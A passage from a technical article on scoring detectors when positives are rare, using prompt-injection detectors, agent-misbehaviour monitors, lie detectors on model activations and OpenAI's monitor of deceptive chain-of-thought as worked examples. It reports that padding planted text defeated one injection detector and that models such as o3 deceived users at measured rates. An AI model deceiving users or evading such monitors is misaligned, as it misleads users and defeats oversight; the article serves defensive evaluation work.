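| 0.1% | 100,000 | fewer than 1 |

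Estimating recall reliably also requires enough positive examples. Brabec and colleagues proved that, at any prevalence, the range of possible precisions is no wider than the larger of the relative uncertainties in recall and the false-positive rate. If both rates are known to within 10% of their values, the range is at most 10 percentage points wide. If recall is known to within 10% but the false-positive rate only to within 50%, the range can be 31 points wide.

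The full-text detector in the AgentDrift table flagged none of the 825 negatives, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Abbasi and colleagues therefore reported its precision at a 2% attack rate as at least 77%, rather than 100%. At a 0.1% attack rate, its precision could be as low as about 15%.

Testers should also set the threshold on one set of data and check whether it still works on the separate set they report on. In the AgentDrift test, the detector that used the order of tool calls caught 68% of attacks at a threshold meant to catch 80%.

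### When the threshold meets new data

Thresholds failed more seriously when the agents' tools changed. Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names at test time, as if every tool were new. The false-positive rate of the detector that used the order of tool calls rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, and its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674. When they hid about half the tool names, the detector that used both behaviour and tools lost its advantage over the one that used behaviour alone.

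None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded sessions from five commercial models. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52. The detector that used behaviour and tools flagged 22.4% of the harmless sessions and 22.5% of the compromised ones. The full-text detector, which was nearly perfect on AgentDrift, had an AUROC of 0.52 on AgentDojo.

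The full-text detector scored 0.996 when the team trained it on other AgentDojo sessions, so the second benchmark was not simply too hard. The detector seems to have learned how each collection was made. Each kind of session in AgentDrift came from its own template, and the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of compromised sessions and in no harmless ones. Searching for those phrases alone gave an AUROC of 0.998.

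Some of the cues were also easy for an attacker to change. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text in AgentDrift cut the recall of the detector that used behaviour and tools from 77% to 3%. The researchers didn't test whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

AlignmentCheck, which the team hadn't trained on either benchmark, did generalize. With Llama, its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930, although Meta had evaluated the prompt on that benchmark and may have refined it there. Its precision at a 2% attack rate was still only 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision was 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift, mostly because the monitor flagged 3.8% of negatives on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift.

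Abbasi and colleagues turned these findings into a checklist for testing such detectors:

1. Report AUROC alongside average precision and the precision at a fixed threshold, at stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%, with uncertainty intervals from the full test set.
2. Describe the negatives behind every precision figure, and give the false-positive rate for each kind of negative and the recall for each kind of attack.
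3. Report how many of the tool calls in the test use tools that appeared in training, and include a test with many new tools.
4. Set thresholds without using test data, and report how they perform on each test set. If new tools are likely, hide some tool names during training.
5. Include a simple detector that reads the text, to show how much the wording alone gives away, and alter any cues that an attacker controls.
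6. When testing on a second benchmark, also train a detector on that benchmark to check that its task is learnable. State how unsuccessful attacks count.
7. Test released monitors in the same way, using their own decision rule at a stated attack rate.

The list is hard to satisfy in full, and the team's own study covers only one pair of benchmarks in one direction. But the first two items require no new data if the testers kept the scores and labels from their original test.

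### Choosing a prevalence and a unit

Often nobody knows how common the positives are. Evaluating a detector at a single guessed prevalence can then mislead, and it lets developers choose the prevalence that suits them. Brabec and colleagues show that the ranking of two detectors by average precision can reverse when the prevalence changes from one in ten to one in 1,000. They recommend plotting precision over a range of prevalences, on a scale where each step is a factor of ten.

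*StepShield* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting agents that misbehave. Its best monitor caught 95.4% of misbehaving agents and flagged 5.6% of the others. This gives a precision of 60% at the test set's base rate of 8.1%, which the paper calls realistic. The table shows what the precision would be at lower base rates for this monitor and two of the detectors from the AgentDrift test.

| Detector | Precision at 10% | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.1% | Prevalence at which half the alarms are true |
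|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StepShield*'s best monitor | 65% | 15% | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| Behaviour and order of tool calls | 63% | 13% | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama, own rule | 30% | 3.7% | 0.4% | 21% |

The last column is f / (r + f), where r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. It is useful when the prevalence is unknown, because judging whether more than one session in 20 is an attack is often easier than estimating the exact rate. A random sample of real items can narrow the range. If 3,000 randomly chosen sessions include no attacks, the rule of three puts the prevalence below about 0.1%, though it sets no lower limit.

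A prevalence also means little without the unit it counts. Suppose a program has 1,000 files with 20 functions each, and four of the files each contain one flawed function. Only 0.02% of the functions are flawed, but 0.4% of the files contain a flaw. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) gives a more extreme case from factory inspection. In one standard set of test photographs, 55.5% of the images show a defect, but only 0.61% of the pixels are part of a defect.

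The same problem affects estimates of what people discuss with chatbots. Cyber Daily quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure for messages is 0.05%, even though it also includes implicit signs. OpenAI cautions in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that small differences in measurement can significantly change estimates of such rare events.

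Recall and the false-positive rate also depend on the unit. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 18% of harmless 20-step sessions. Combining the 1% step rate with the prevalence among sessions would make the monitor's precision look far too high. Recall, false-positive rate and prevalence must all use the same unit, and the most useful unit is whatever the analyst opens when an alarm comes in. For AlignmentCheck that is the session, because its rule flags the whole session when any step looks wrong.

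## Accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation on one detector

Most papers compress a detector's results at a fixed threshold into one number. Five such scores are common:

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so the two classes count equally whatever their sizes.
- Youden's index, J, is recall minus the false-positive rate. It contains the same information as balanced accuracy, but a useless detector scores 0 instead of 0.5. The net score for pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions is also J.
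- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In counts, it is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between verdict and truth. It is 1 for perfect verdicts, 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth and −1 for verdicts that are always wrong.

The table gives these scores for the example detector, which has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The last two columns are for detectors that ignore their input. If a score in those columns depends on prevalence, the three values are for prevalences of 50%, 1% and 0.1%.

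| Score | 50% positive | 1% positive | 0.1% positive | Flagging nothing | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.5, 0.99, 0.999 | 0.5, 0.01, 0.001 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Youden's J | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.923 | 0.263 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.667, 0.020, 0.002 |
| MCC | 0.851 | 0.360 | 0.122 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision, for comparison | 0.947 | 0.154 | 0.018 | undefined | 0.5, 0.01, 0.001 |

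Accuracy rises slightly as positives become rare, even though precision falls sharply. At 1% and 0.1% prevalence, flagging nothing is more accurate than using the detector. Misses and false alarms reduce accuracy equally, so flagging cases improves accuracy only if a flagged case is more likely to be positive than negative. For the example detector, this requires a prevalence above 5.3%.

Balanced accuracy and J stay constant because they don't depend on prevalence. They describe the detector well but don't show what share of its alarms are true. Balanced accuracy is 0.925 both when 95% of alarms are true and when 2% are. Choosing the threshold that maximises either measure minimises the total harm from errors only if one miss is as bad as (1 − π)/π false alarms, which is 999 at a prevalence of 0.1%.

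F1 does fall along with precision, but it ignores true negatives and depends only on the ratio of hits to errors. At 1% prevalence, the detector makes 900 hits and 5,050 errors in 100,000 items, and F1 would be the same if it also correctly cleared a million more harmless items.

### Deriving the Matthews correlation

The MCC uses all four counts. With TP for hits, FN for misses, FP for false alarms and TN for negatives correctly passed, it is

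MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Suppose there are N items. Then TP = Nπr, FN = Nπ(1 − r), FP = N(1 − π)f and TN = N(1 − π)(1 − f). Substituting these into the top line gives

N²π(1 − π) × [r(1 − f) − f(1 − r)] = N²π(1 − π)(r − f)

Let q be the share of all items that the detector flags. The four sums under the root are the numbers of flagged items, positives, negatives and passed items, or Nq, Nπ, N(1 − π) and N(1 − q). Dividing and cancelling leaves

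MCC = (r − f) × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

The first factor, J, is zero whenever the detector flags both classes at the same rate, so a useless detector has an MCC of zero at every prevalence. The second factor depends on the prevalence and on q, the share of cases the detector flags. For the example detector at 1% prevalence, q is 5.85%, and the MCC is 0.85 × √(0.0099 / 0.0551), or 0.36.

When positives are rare, the MCC is close to the square root of J × precision, so it falls more slowly than precision as positives become rarer. When prevalence drops from 50% to 0.1%, the example detector's precision falls by a factor of 53 and its MCC by a factor of only 7.

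MCCs from test sets with different shares of positives therefore can't be compared. The example detector scores 0.85 on a balanced set. To score that at 0.1% prevalence with the same recall, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, more than 200 times lower than its actual rate. Testers who know each detector's recall and false-positive rate can use the formula to compare detectors at the prevalence they expect.

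The formula is also undefined for a detector that flags everything or nothing, because it gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replace the zeros with a tiny number and show that the score then tends to 0. If a test contains only one class and every verdict is right, they set the MCC to 1. AISLE's first FreeBSD test, with eight hits and no negatives, would score a perfect 1 under that rule.

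### What an F1 of 0.667 can mean

Flagging everything gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of positives, or two-thirds on a balanced set. Any F1 from a test with many positives has to be compared with that baseline. For example, MultiVer had an F1 of 61.4% on vulnerable and repaired Python functions, where flagging every function would have scored 66.2%.

*PreAct-Bench* is a benchmark for predicting unethical acts from an agent's early steps. Its main results are F1 scores on balanced sets, in which each unethical plan has an ethical counterpart for the same task. Human annotators averaged 0.907. The best models were GPT-5-mini (0.852), Gemma3-27B (0.839) and GPT-5.4 (0.815). GPT-5-mini had also generated the plans.

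Further down the ranking, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small general model, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas. Three versions of Qwen3Guard, a model built specifically to flag unsafe content, averaged between 0.175 and 0.261. The guard models did do badly, since scores that low on a balanced set mean they caught at most about 30% of the unethical plans. But a monitor that flagged every plan would also score 0.667 in every area, so the small model's higher rank is not evidence of skill.

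It is unclear from the published figures what Qwen3-0.6B did, because another table in the paper lists a model of that name as missing about three-quarters of the unethical plans, which rules out an F1 of 0.667. The evidence is clearer for Gemma3-4B, which also averaged an F1 of 0.667. In three areas it missed no unethical plans and had a precision of 8% at an assumed prevalence of 8%. The table in this section compares it with three other monitors on the plans about academic life. The false-positive rates, J and MCC are calculated from the published miss rates and precisions.

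| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | J | MCC | Precision at 8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 91.5% | 14% | 0.891 | 0.775 | 0.776 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0% | 0.876 | 0.780 | 0.800 | at least 82% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 0% | 0.671 | 0.505 | 0.581 | at least 75% |
| Gemma3-4B | 100% | 99.5% | 0.668 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 8% |

(The lower limits allow for a false-positive rate of up to 1.5%, which is compatible with no false alarms on 200 ethical plans.)

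Qwen3-4B caught half the unethical plans with no false alarms, and Gemma3-4B flagged almost every plan, yet their F1 scores differ by only 0.003. Their J and MCC scores are far apart. At the top of the table, Gemma3-27B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but if 8% of plans were unethical, nearly two-thirds of Gemma3-27B's alarms would be false.

The balanced test also affects one of the benchmark's main conclusions, that letting models reason before they answer makes them worse monitors. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B's average F1 fell from 0.727 to 0.627. But on the academic plans, its false-positive rate fell from 8.5% to zero while its recall fell from 80% to 60.5%. If 8% of plans were unethical, these changes would raise its MCC from 0.56 to 0.76 and its F1 from 0.58 to 0.75. So reasoning made this monitor worse when half the plans were unethical, but would probably make it better when few are.

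*PreAct-Bench* also used F1 to filter its human baseline, dropping annotators who scored below 0.3. On a balanced sample, this cutoff removes people who flag very little but keeps anyone who flags everything.

### The case for the Matthews correlation

Chicco and Jurman argue that researchers in every field should prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to accuracy and F1, because it is high only when a classifier does well on both classes. In one of their examples, a test set has 91 sick patients and 9 healthy ones. The classifier correctly identifies 90 of the sick patients but also labels all 9 healthy patients as sick. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03.

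F1 also depends on which class the tester calls positive. If "healthy" becomes the positive class in that example, F1 drops from 0.95 to 0, while the MCC doesn't change. Chicco and Jurman calculated both scores for all 21 million possible sets of results on 500 items and found that the MCC can vary by about 1 for a given F1. An F1 of 0.7, for example, could occur with an MCC anywhere from roughly −0.3 to 0.7.

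In this example 91% of the patients are positive, so it is less relevant to rare positives than it looks. Chicco and Jurman also give a case with 10 sick patients and 90 healthy ones, where the classifier flags 9 of the sick and 89 of the healthy. F1 is 0.17 and the MCC is −0.19, so a reader could tell from either score that the classifier does badly. F1 overstates a detector's performance mainly when positives are common, as they very often are in tests but seldom are where people use detectors.

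*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) proposes the MCC as the standard score in place of AUROC. But the MCC covers only one threshold, while AUROC covers all of them, so a low MCC alone doesn't show whether the detector ranks cases poorly or the threshold is badly placed.

### The case against it

*On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (2020) disputes the common belief that the MCC works whatever the sizes of the classes. It reports that the score "deteriorates seriously" on imbalanced data and concludes that the MCC is unsuitable for it. The example detector's MCC does drop, from 0.851 to 0.122. This is misleading as a measure of how good the detector is, since the detector hasn't changed, but the score should drop if it is meant to show how closely the detector's verdicts will match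 the truth in a population with few positives.

Guidance for practitioners tends not to mention that the MCC depends on prevalence, as the formula above shows. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, endorses the MCC for imbalanced data and warns that precision, accuracy and F1 depend on prevalence, but does not include the MCC in that warning. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess clinical AI, calls the MCC robust but notes that there is still no agreed standard score.

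Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, raises another objection, that a high MCC may reflect faulty labels. He simulated a classifier no better than a coin toss, and it got a high apparent MCC when scored against labels that were 30% wrong, with the errors on items the classifier also got wrong. For example, suppose 1,000 items are half positive and half negative, and the classifier gets 500 wrong. If the labels repeat 300 of those mistakes, split evenly between the classes, the classifier appears to be right on 800 items and to have an MCC of 0.6.

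Such labels would inflate accuracy and F1 as well, so this is no reason to go back to those metrics. Label errors can also distort J. Foody notes that advocates of the MCC recommend J where imbalance is the concern because it doesn't depend on prevalence, but that holds only if the labels are right. In another of his scenarios, a classifier has a true J of 0.60, 10% of items are positive and the labels are wrong on a random 10% of each class. Half the items labelled positive are then really negative, and J appears to be about 0.29.

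### Matthews correlation in tests of code

In *SAGE*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) prefer the MCC because vulnerable functions are rare in their test data, making up only 2.2% of PrimeVul. SAGE is a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and amplifies the parts associated with flaws. The table compares one version of it with Claude Opus 4.5 on 24,788 PrimeVul functions. The false-positive rates and d′, the signal-detection measure of discrimination, are calculated from the published scores.

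| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Balanced accuracy | MCC | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5% | 38.0% | 4.9% | 0.737 | 0.143 | 1.36 |
| SAGE, one version | 32.1% | 3.4% | 17.8% | 0.644 | 0.216 | 1.36 |

Claude Opus 4.5 has higher balanced accuracy, but SAGE has a higher MCC. If their scores are normally distributed, the two discriminate equally well, and SAGE's MCC is higher entirely because it flags fewer cases. SAGE raises between four and five false alarms for each flaw it finds, compared with about 20 for Claude, but it misses two-thirds of the flaws. A team with little time for review would choose SAGE, although it might get a similar result from Claude with a stricter threshold.

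Shan and colleagues tested a detector that found 99.8% of the flaws by flagging almost every function. Its balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely above the 0.5 of a useless detector. They distrust balanced accuracy partly because they think flagging nearly everything inflates it, but their own results don't support that. The metric's real weakness here is that each false alarm lowers the score very little when there are 44 harmless functions for every vulnerable one.

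Matthews correlation adds less on balanced data. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (Wang, 2026) tested several systems on 132 vulnerable functions and 130 repaired ones from a collection of artificial test programs. Every system caught every flaw, so they differed only in false alarms.

| System | False-positive rate | F1 | J | MCC |
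|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck, a conventional code analyser | 100% | 0.670 | 0 | 0 |
| Three language-model experts | 91.5% | 0.689 | 0.085 | 0.211 |
| One expert | 81.5% | 0.714 | 0.185 | 0.320 |
| Three experts in parallel, then a second model checking them | 60.0% | 0.772 | 0.400 | 0.501 |
| Three experts in sequence, then the same check | 56.2% | 0.783 | 0.438 | 0.531 |

All four scores rank the systems in the same order, as does the false-positive rate alone. The MCC shows more clearly than F1 that Cppcheck's verdicts are worthless. But an MCC of 0.501 could make a system that wrongly flagged 60% of the repaired functions look better than it is. If one function in a hundred were vulnerable, the same true-positive and false-positive rates would give an MCC of 0.08 and a precision under 2%.

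The strongest argument for reporting the MCC comes from a related task, identifying which automatically generated bug fixes are correct. Programs that repair bugs often produce patches that pass the available tests without fixing the bug. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, tested tools that try to pick out the correct patches. In one set of 798 patches, 16% were correct. The best tool had an accuracy of 0.80, lower than the 0.84 it would have scored by rejecting every patch. Its MCC of 0.30 shows that it still separated correct patches from incorrect ones better than chance.

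F1 failed in the opposite direction on a second set, which had 169 patches. The tool with the highest F1, 0.53, accepted 89% of the correct patches and 88% of the wrong ones. Accepting every patch would have given an F1 of about 0.54. No tool's MCC on this set was significantly above zero.

Williams and colleagues also calculated the MCC separately for each bug, where it can be undefined, so they replaced every zero count with a tiny constant. If all the patches for a bug are wrong and a tool rejects them all, this rule gives the tool an MCC of 0.50, whereas Chicco and Jurman's convention would give it 1. The best tool's median MCC across bugs in the first set was also 0.50, which may partly reflect the rule.

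### Choosing a score for the question

| What someone wants to know | Score to use |
|---|---|
| How often will the verdict be right? | Accuracy at the expected prevalence, next to the accuracy of flagging nothing |
| How well does the detector separate the classes at this threshold? | J or balanced accuracy |
| Would another threshold help? | AUROC, or recall at several fixed false-positive rates |
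| How many hits will there be for each error, if misses and false alarms count the same? | F1 at the expected prevalence, next to the F1 of flagging everything |
| How closely will verdicts follow the truth in a given population? | MCC at that population's prevalence |
| What share of the alarms will be real? | Precision at the expected prevalence |

Someone who can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm doesn't need any of these scores. Suppose a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms. In 100,000 items of which 1% are positive, the example detector's 100 misses and 4,950 false alarms are together as bad as 9,950 false alarms. Flagging nothing would be as bad as 50,000 false alarms and flagging everything would produce 99,000, so the detector is well worth using despite its F1 of 0.26. At 0.1% prevalence, its errors would be as bad as 5,495 false alarms, compared with 5,000 for flagging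 nothing, so flagging nothing would be better.

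## Calibration: what a stated confidence means when prevalence changes

Many detectors output a probability instead of a verdict. If a detector gives a function a 95% probability of being vulnerable, a reader will probably assume that about 95 of every 100 functions with that score are vulnerable. This is true only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies. Even a detector that was perfectly calibrated in a test will usually become miscalibrated when prevalence changes.

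### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, testers sort items into groups by stated probability (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compare the average probability in each group with the share of its items that are positive. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average probability. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two figures, weighted by the number of items nₖ in each group:

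ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |share positiveₖ − average probabilityₖ|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each item's stated probability and its true label, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Lower is better for both measures.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can mislead when positives are rare. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always stating the overall rate. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a detector that answers "0.1%" for every item has an ECE of zero but doesn't distinguish positives from negatives.

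The Brier score is harder to game, because only the true probabilities minimise it. But the constant answer still gets a Brier score of 0.000999. If the example detector gave the correct probabilities, 1.8% for every item it flags and 0.01% for every item it passes, its Brier score would be 0.000984. That is only 1.5% lower, even though the detector would flag 90% of the positives.

An average over all items can also hide large errors on the few that matter. If a detector gives 100 of 100,000 items a probability of 95%, and only two of those 100 are positive, its stated confidence is 93 percentage points too high on the items people are most likely to examine, yet those items add less than 0.001 to the ECE. Testers should therefore report the highest-scoring group separately, with the number of items and the number of positives in it.

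### Correcting for a new prevalence

A calibrated probability reflects both the evidence about the item and the prevalence in the test. Bayes' rule makes it easy to replace one prevalence with another, by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. If half the test items were positive, the prior odds in the test set were 1 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the item's odds fall to 19 to 999, a probability of about 1.9%. The table applies the same correction to other scores.

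| Score calibrated on a balanced set | Probability at 1% prevalence | Probability at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% |

If a model's scores are calibrated at 50% prevalence, then at 0.1% prevalence an item needs a score of 99.9% to have an even chance of being positive. A model that answers in whole percentages can't give that score. Its "99%" corresponds to a probability of about 9%, and its "100%" implies infinite odds, so correcting for prevalence can't lower it.

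Like the formula for precision, the correction assumes that only the proportions of positives and negatives have changed. Often the items themselves change too. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained simple classifiers to recognise a language model's deceptive answers from its internal activity. When the training and test answers came from the same collection, detectors set to 90% recall flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers for all but the smallest models. When the training data came from a different collection, detectors for one family of models flagged more than 30% of truthful answers.

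If 1% of answers were deceptive, raising the false-positive rate from 3% to 30% would cut precision from 23% to 2.9% with no change in prevalence. Adjusting the prior odds can't fix this, because truthful answers now get different scores. The tester needs new labelled answers from the setting where the detector will run.

### How well calibrated language models are

The correction also assumes that the scores were calibrated in the test, and language models' scores often aren't. A score can be the confidence a model states in words or numbers, or the probability it assigns to a particular answer, such as "vulnerable", as its next token (a word or part of a word).

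Researchers disagree about whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities work better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that in 2023 Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated, while in 2024 Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better for less common questions. Its own results suggest that which one does better can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are the same. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback can harm the calibration of a model's output probabilities.

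*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) tested how well three models could judge whether code they had written was secure. All three were overconfident, and changing the randomness of their sampling made little difference. Token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.80, meaning that confidence and actual accuracy differed by an average of about 80 percentage points. The study also measured "False Trust", the rate at which insecure code would skip review because the model was at least 80% confident that it was secure. Models may judge other people's code differently, but a developer who lets a model decide which of its own changes need review would face this problem.

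Monitors of AI agents show a similar pattern. *PreAct-Bench* asked each monitor about each plan several times and treated the share of "unethical" verdicts as its probability. Most models, including GPT-5.4, gave probabilities near the extremes, whereas human ratings of the same plans were spread fairly evenly. Of the eight model versions compared, Gemma3-27B was furthest from the human ratings, despite its high F1. Reasoning before answering brought two Qwen models closer to the human ratings but lowered their F1. These results compare models with people's opinions rather than with outcomes, so they measure agreement about uncertainty more than calibration.

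Testers can often improve calibration using labelled examples. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds score by the same number to make the scores more or less extreme. Isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape, provided that a higher score never means a lower probability. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tried both on models that classified conflict events in Nigeria and Cameroon. Before these adjustments, the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.128 to 0.374, so the worst was well above the 0.25 that a model would get by always answering 50%.

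Isotonic regression lowered the Brier scores by an average of 17% in Nigeria and 28% in Cameroon, while temperature scaling barely changed them. One possible reason is that temperature scaling leaves a score of 50% unchanged, so it can't remove a bias towards one class. Isotonic regression can remove it, but needs enough positives among the high scores to fit the curve there, and rare classes have few.

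### Setting a threshold from costs

With a calibrated probability p, the best threshold depends only on the costs of the two errors. Passing an item has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is worthwhile when the first is larger, which means when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

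If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the threshold for flagging an item is a probability of 1/51, or about 2%. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula because the probability already accounts for it. But if the scores come from a balanced test and the true prevalence is 0.1%, a probability of 2% corresponds to a score of about 0.952. Applying the 2% threshold to the uncorrected scores would flag items with as little as one chance in 50,000 of being positive.

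With this weighting of misses and false alarms, the example detector's threshold so far was worse than flagging nothing at 0.1% prevalence, but another threshold can be better. The table gives the outcomes for 100,000 items, 100 of them positive, if the detector's scores follow two bell curves. The last column counts each miss as 50 false alarms.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Hits | False alarms | Total cost |
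|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a balanced set | 99.7% | 45% | 100 | 44,900 | 44,900 |
| Used so far | 90% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 5,495 |
| Best for 0.1% prevalence | 67% | 0.64% | 67 | 640 | 2,300 |
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

At the threshold that is best for a balanced set, the detector causes nine times as much loss as flagging nothing. At the right threshold, it causes less than half as much loss as flagging nothing, even though fewer than one in ten of its alarms are real.

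*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on three sets of test questions. It found that the models' confidence stayed about as well calibrated as before, but that they did not decline more questions as the penalty grew. If detectors behave the same way, it is safer to ask the model only for a probability and have ordinary software apply the threshold than to explain in the prompt how serious each kind of error is and let the model decide what to flag.

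### From the share flagged to the true rate

Sometimes the aim is to estimate how common the positives are, rather than to find them. The share of items that a detector flags, q, is a poor estimate because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses:

q = πr + (1 − π)f

Solving for π gives the true rate:

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers and adds confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in the error rates.

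At a prevalence of 0.1%, the example detector flags 5.085% of items, about 51 times the true rate. With the exact error rates, the formula gives the true prevalence, (0.05085 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.001. But if the tester had measured the false-positive rate as 5.1% instead of 5.0%, the estimate would be −0.02%, which is impossible. With 4.9%, it would be 0.22%, more than twice the true prevalence. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take about 180,000 labelled negatives.

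Recall matters much less here than the false-alarm rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false alarms inflate the uncorrected rate in proportion to f/π, which is 50 for the example detector, whereas misses can at most reduce it to zero. According to the same paper, the correction goes wrong if testers measure the error rates on a convenient sample that is easier to judge than the content that matters most.

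The correction can be fragile when the false-positive rate is estimated from only a few errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly judged 3 of the 94 other pairs similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The researchers then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs and set the estimate to zero wherever GPT-5.4 flagged less than 3.2%. With only three false positives, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. If GPT-5.4 flagged 3% of pairs, the true share of similar pairs could therefore be zero or nearly 3%. The researchers' intervals allow for this uncertainty.

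The estimator also becomes unstable when recall is close to the false-positive rate, because its denominator, Youden's J (recall minus the false-positive rate), is then close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

When the false-positive rate is unknown, the flagged share q still limits both the true rate and the false-positive rate. Hits can't exceed the number of flags, so at recall r the true rate is at most q/r. For a detector that does better than chance, the false-positive rate is at most q. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults in agents handling customer transactions and flagged nothing in one batch. The paper concludes that a flagged share near zero is uninformative about the true rate. This is too strong if recall is known, since no flags in 1,000 items at a recall of 20% would put the true rate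 below about 1.5%. But that limit holds only if the recall figure applies to the faults in that batch, and it may not, because a judge may miss some kinds of fault every time.

### Flagged deception in OpenAI's traffic

For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI estimated how often its models deceive users by running a monitor on a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier model, and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. On a separate internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%.

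The Rogan–Gladen estimator requires the false-positive rate, which the card doesn't give. Calculating that rate from precision and recall requires the share of deceptive conversations in the internal set, which the card doesn't give either. The table shows the results for several possible shares.

| Deceptive share of the internal set | Implied false-positive rate | Estimated true rate, o3 | Estimated true rate, gpt-5-thinking |
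|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 3.2% | below zero |
| 50% | 19.7% | below zero | below zero |

If half the conversations in the internal set were deceptive, a common split in tests, the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. Its error rate on honest conversations can't have been that high in real traffic, because it flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses in total. Either the set contained few deceptive conversations, or its honest ones were much harder to judge than ordinary traffic. In the second case, the published precision is little help in estimating how many production flags were right.

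If the monitor has the same error rates on both models, its 81% precision can't apply to both, because deception was rarer in gpt-5-thinking's responses than in o3's. If 81% was right for o3, about 1.4% of gpt-5-thinking's responses were deceptive, and the monitor's precision on that model was only about 55%.

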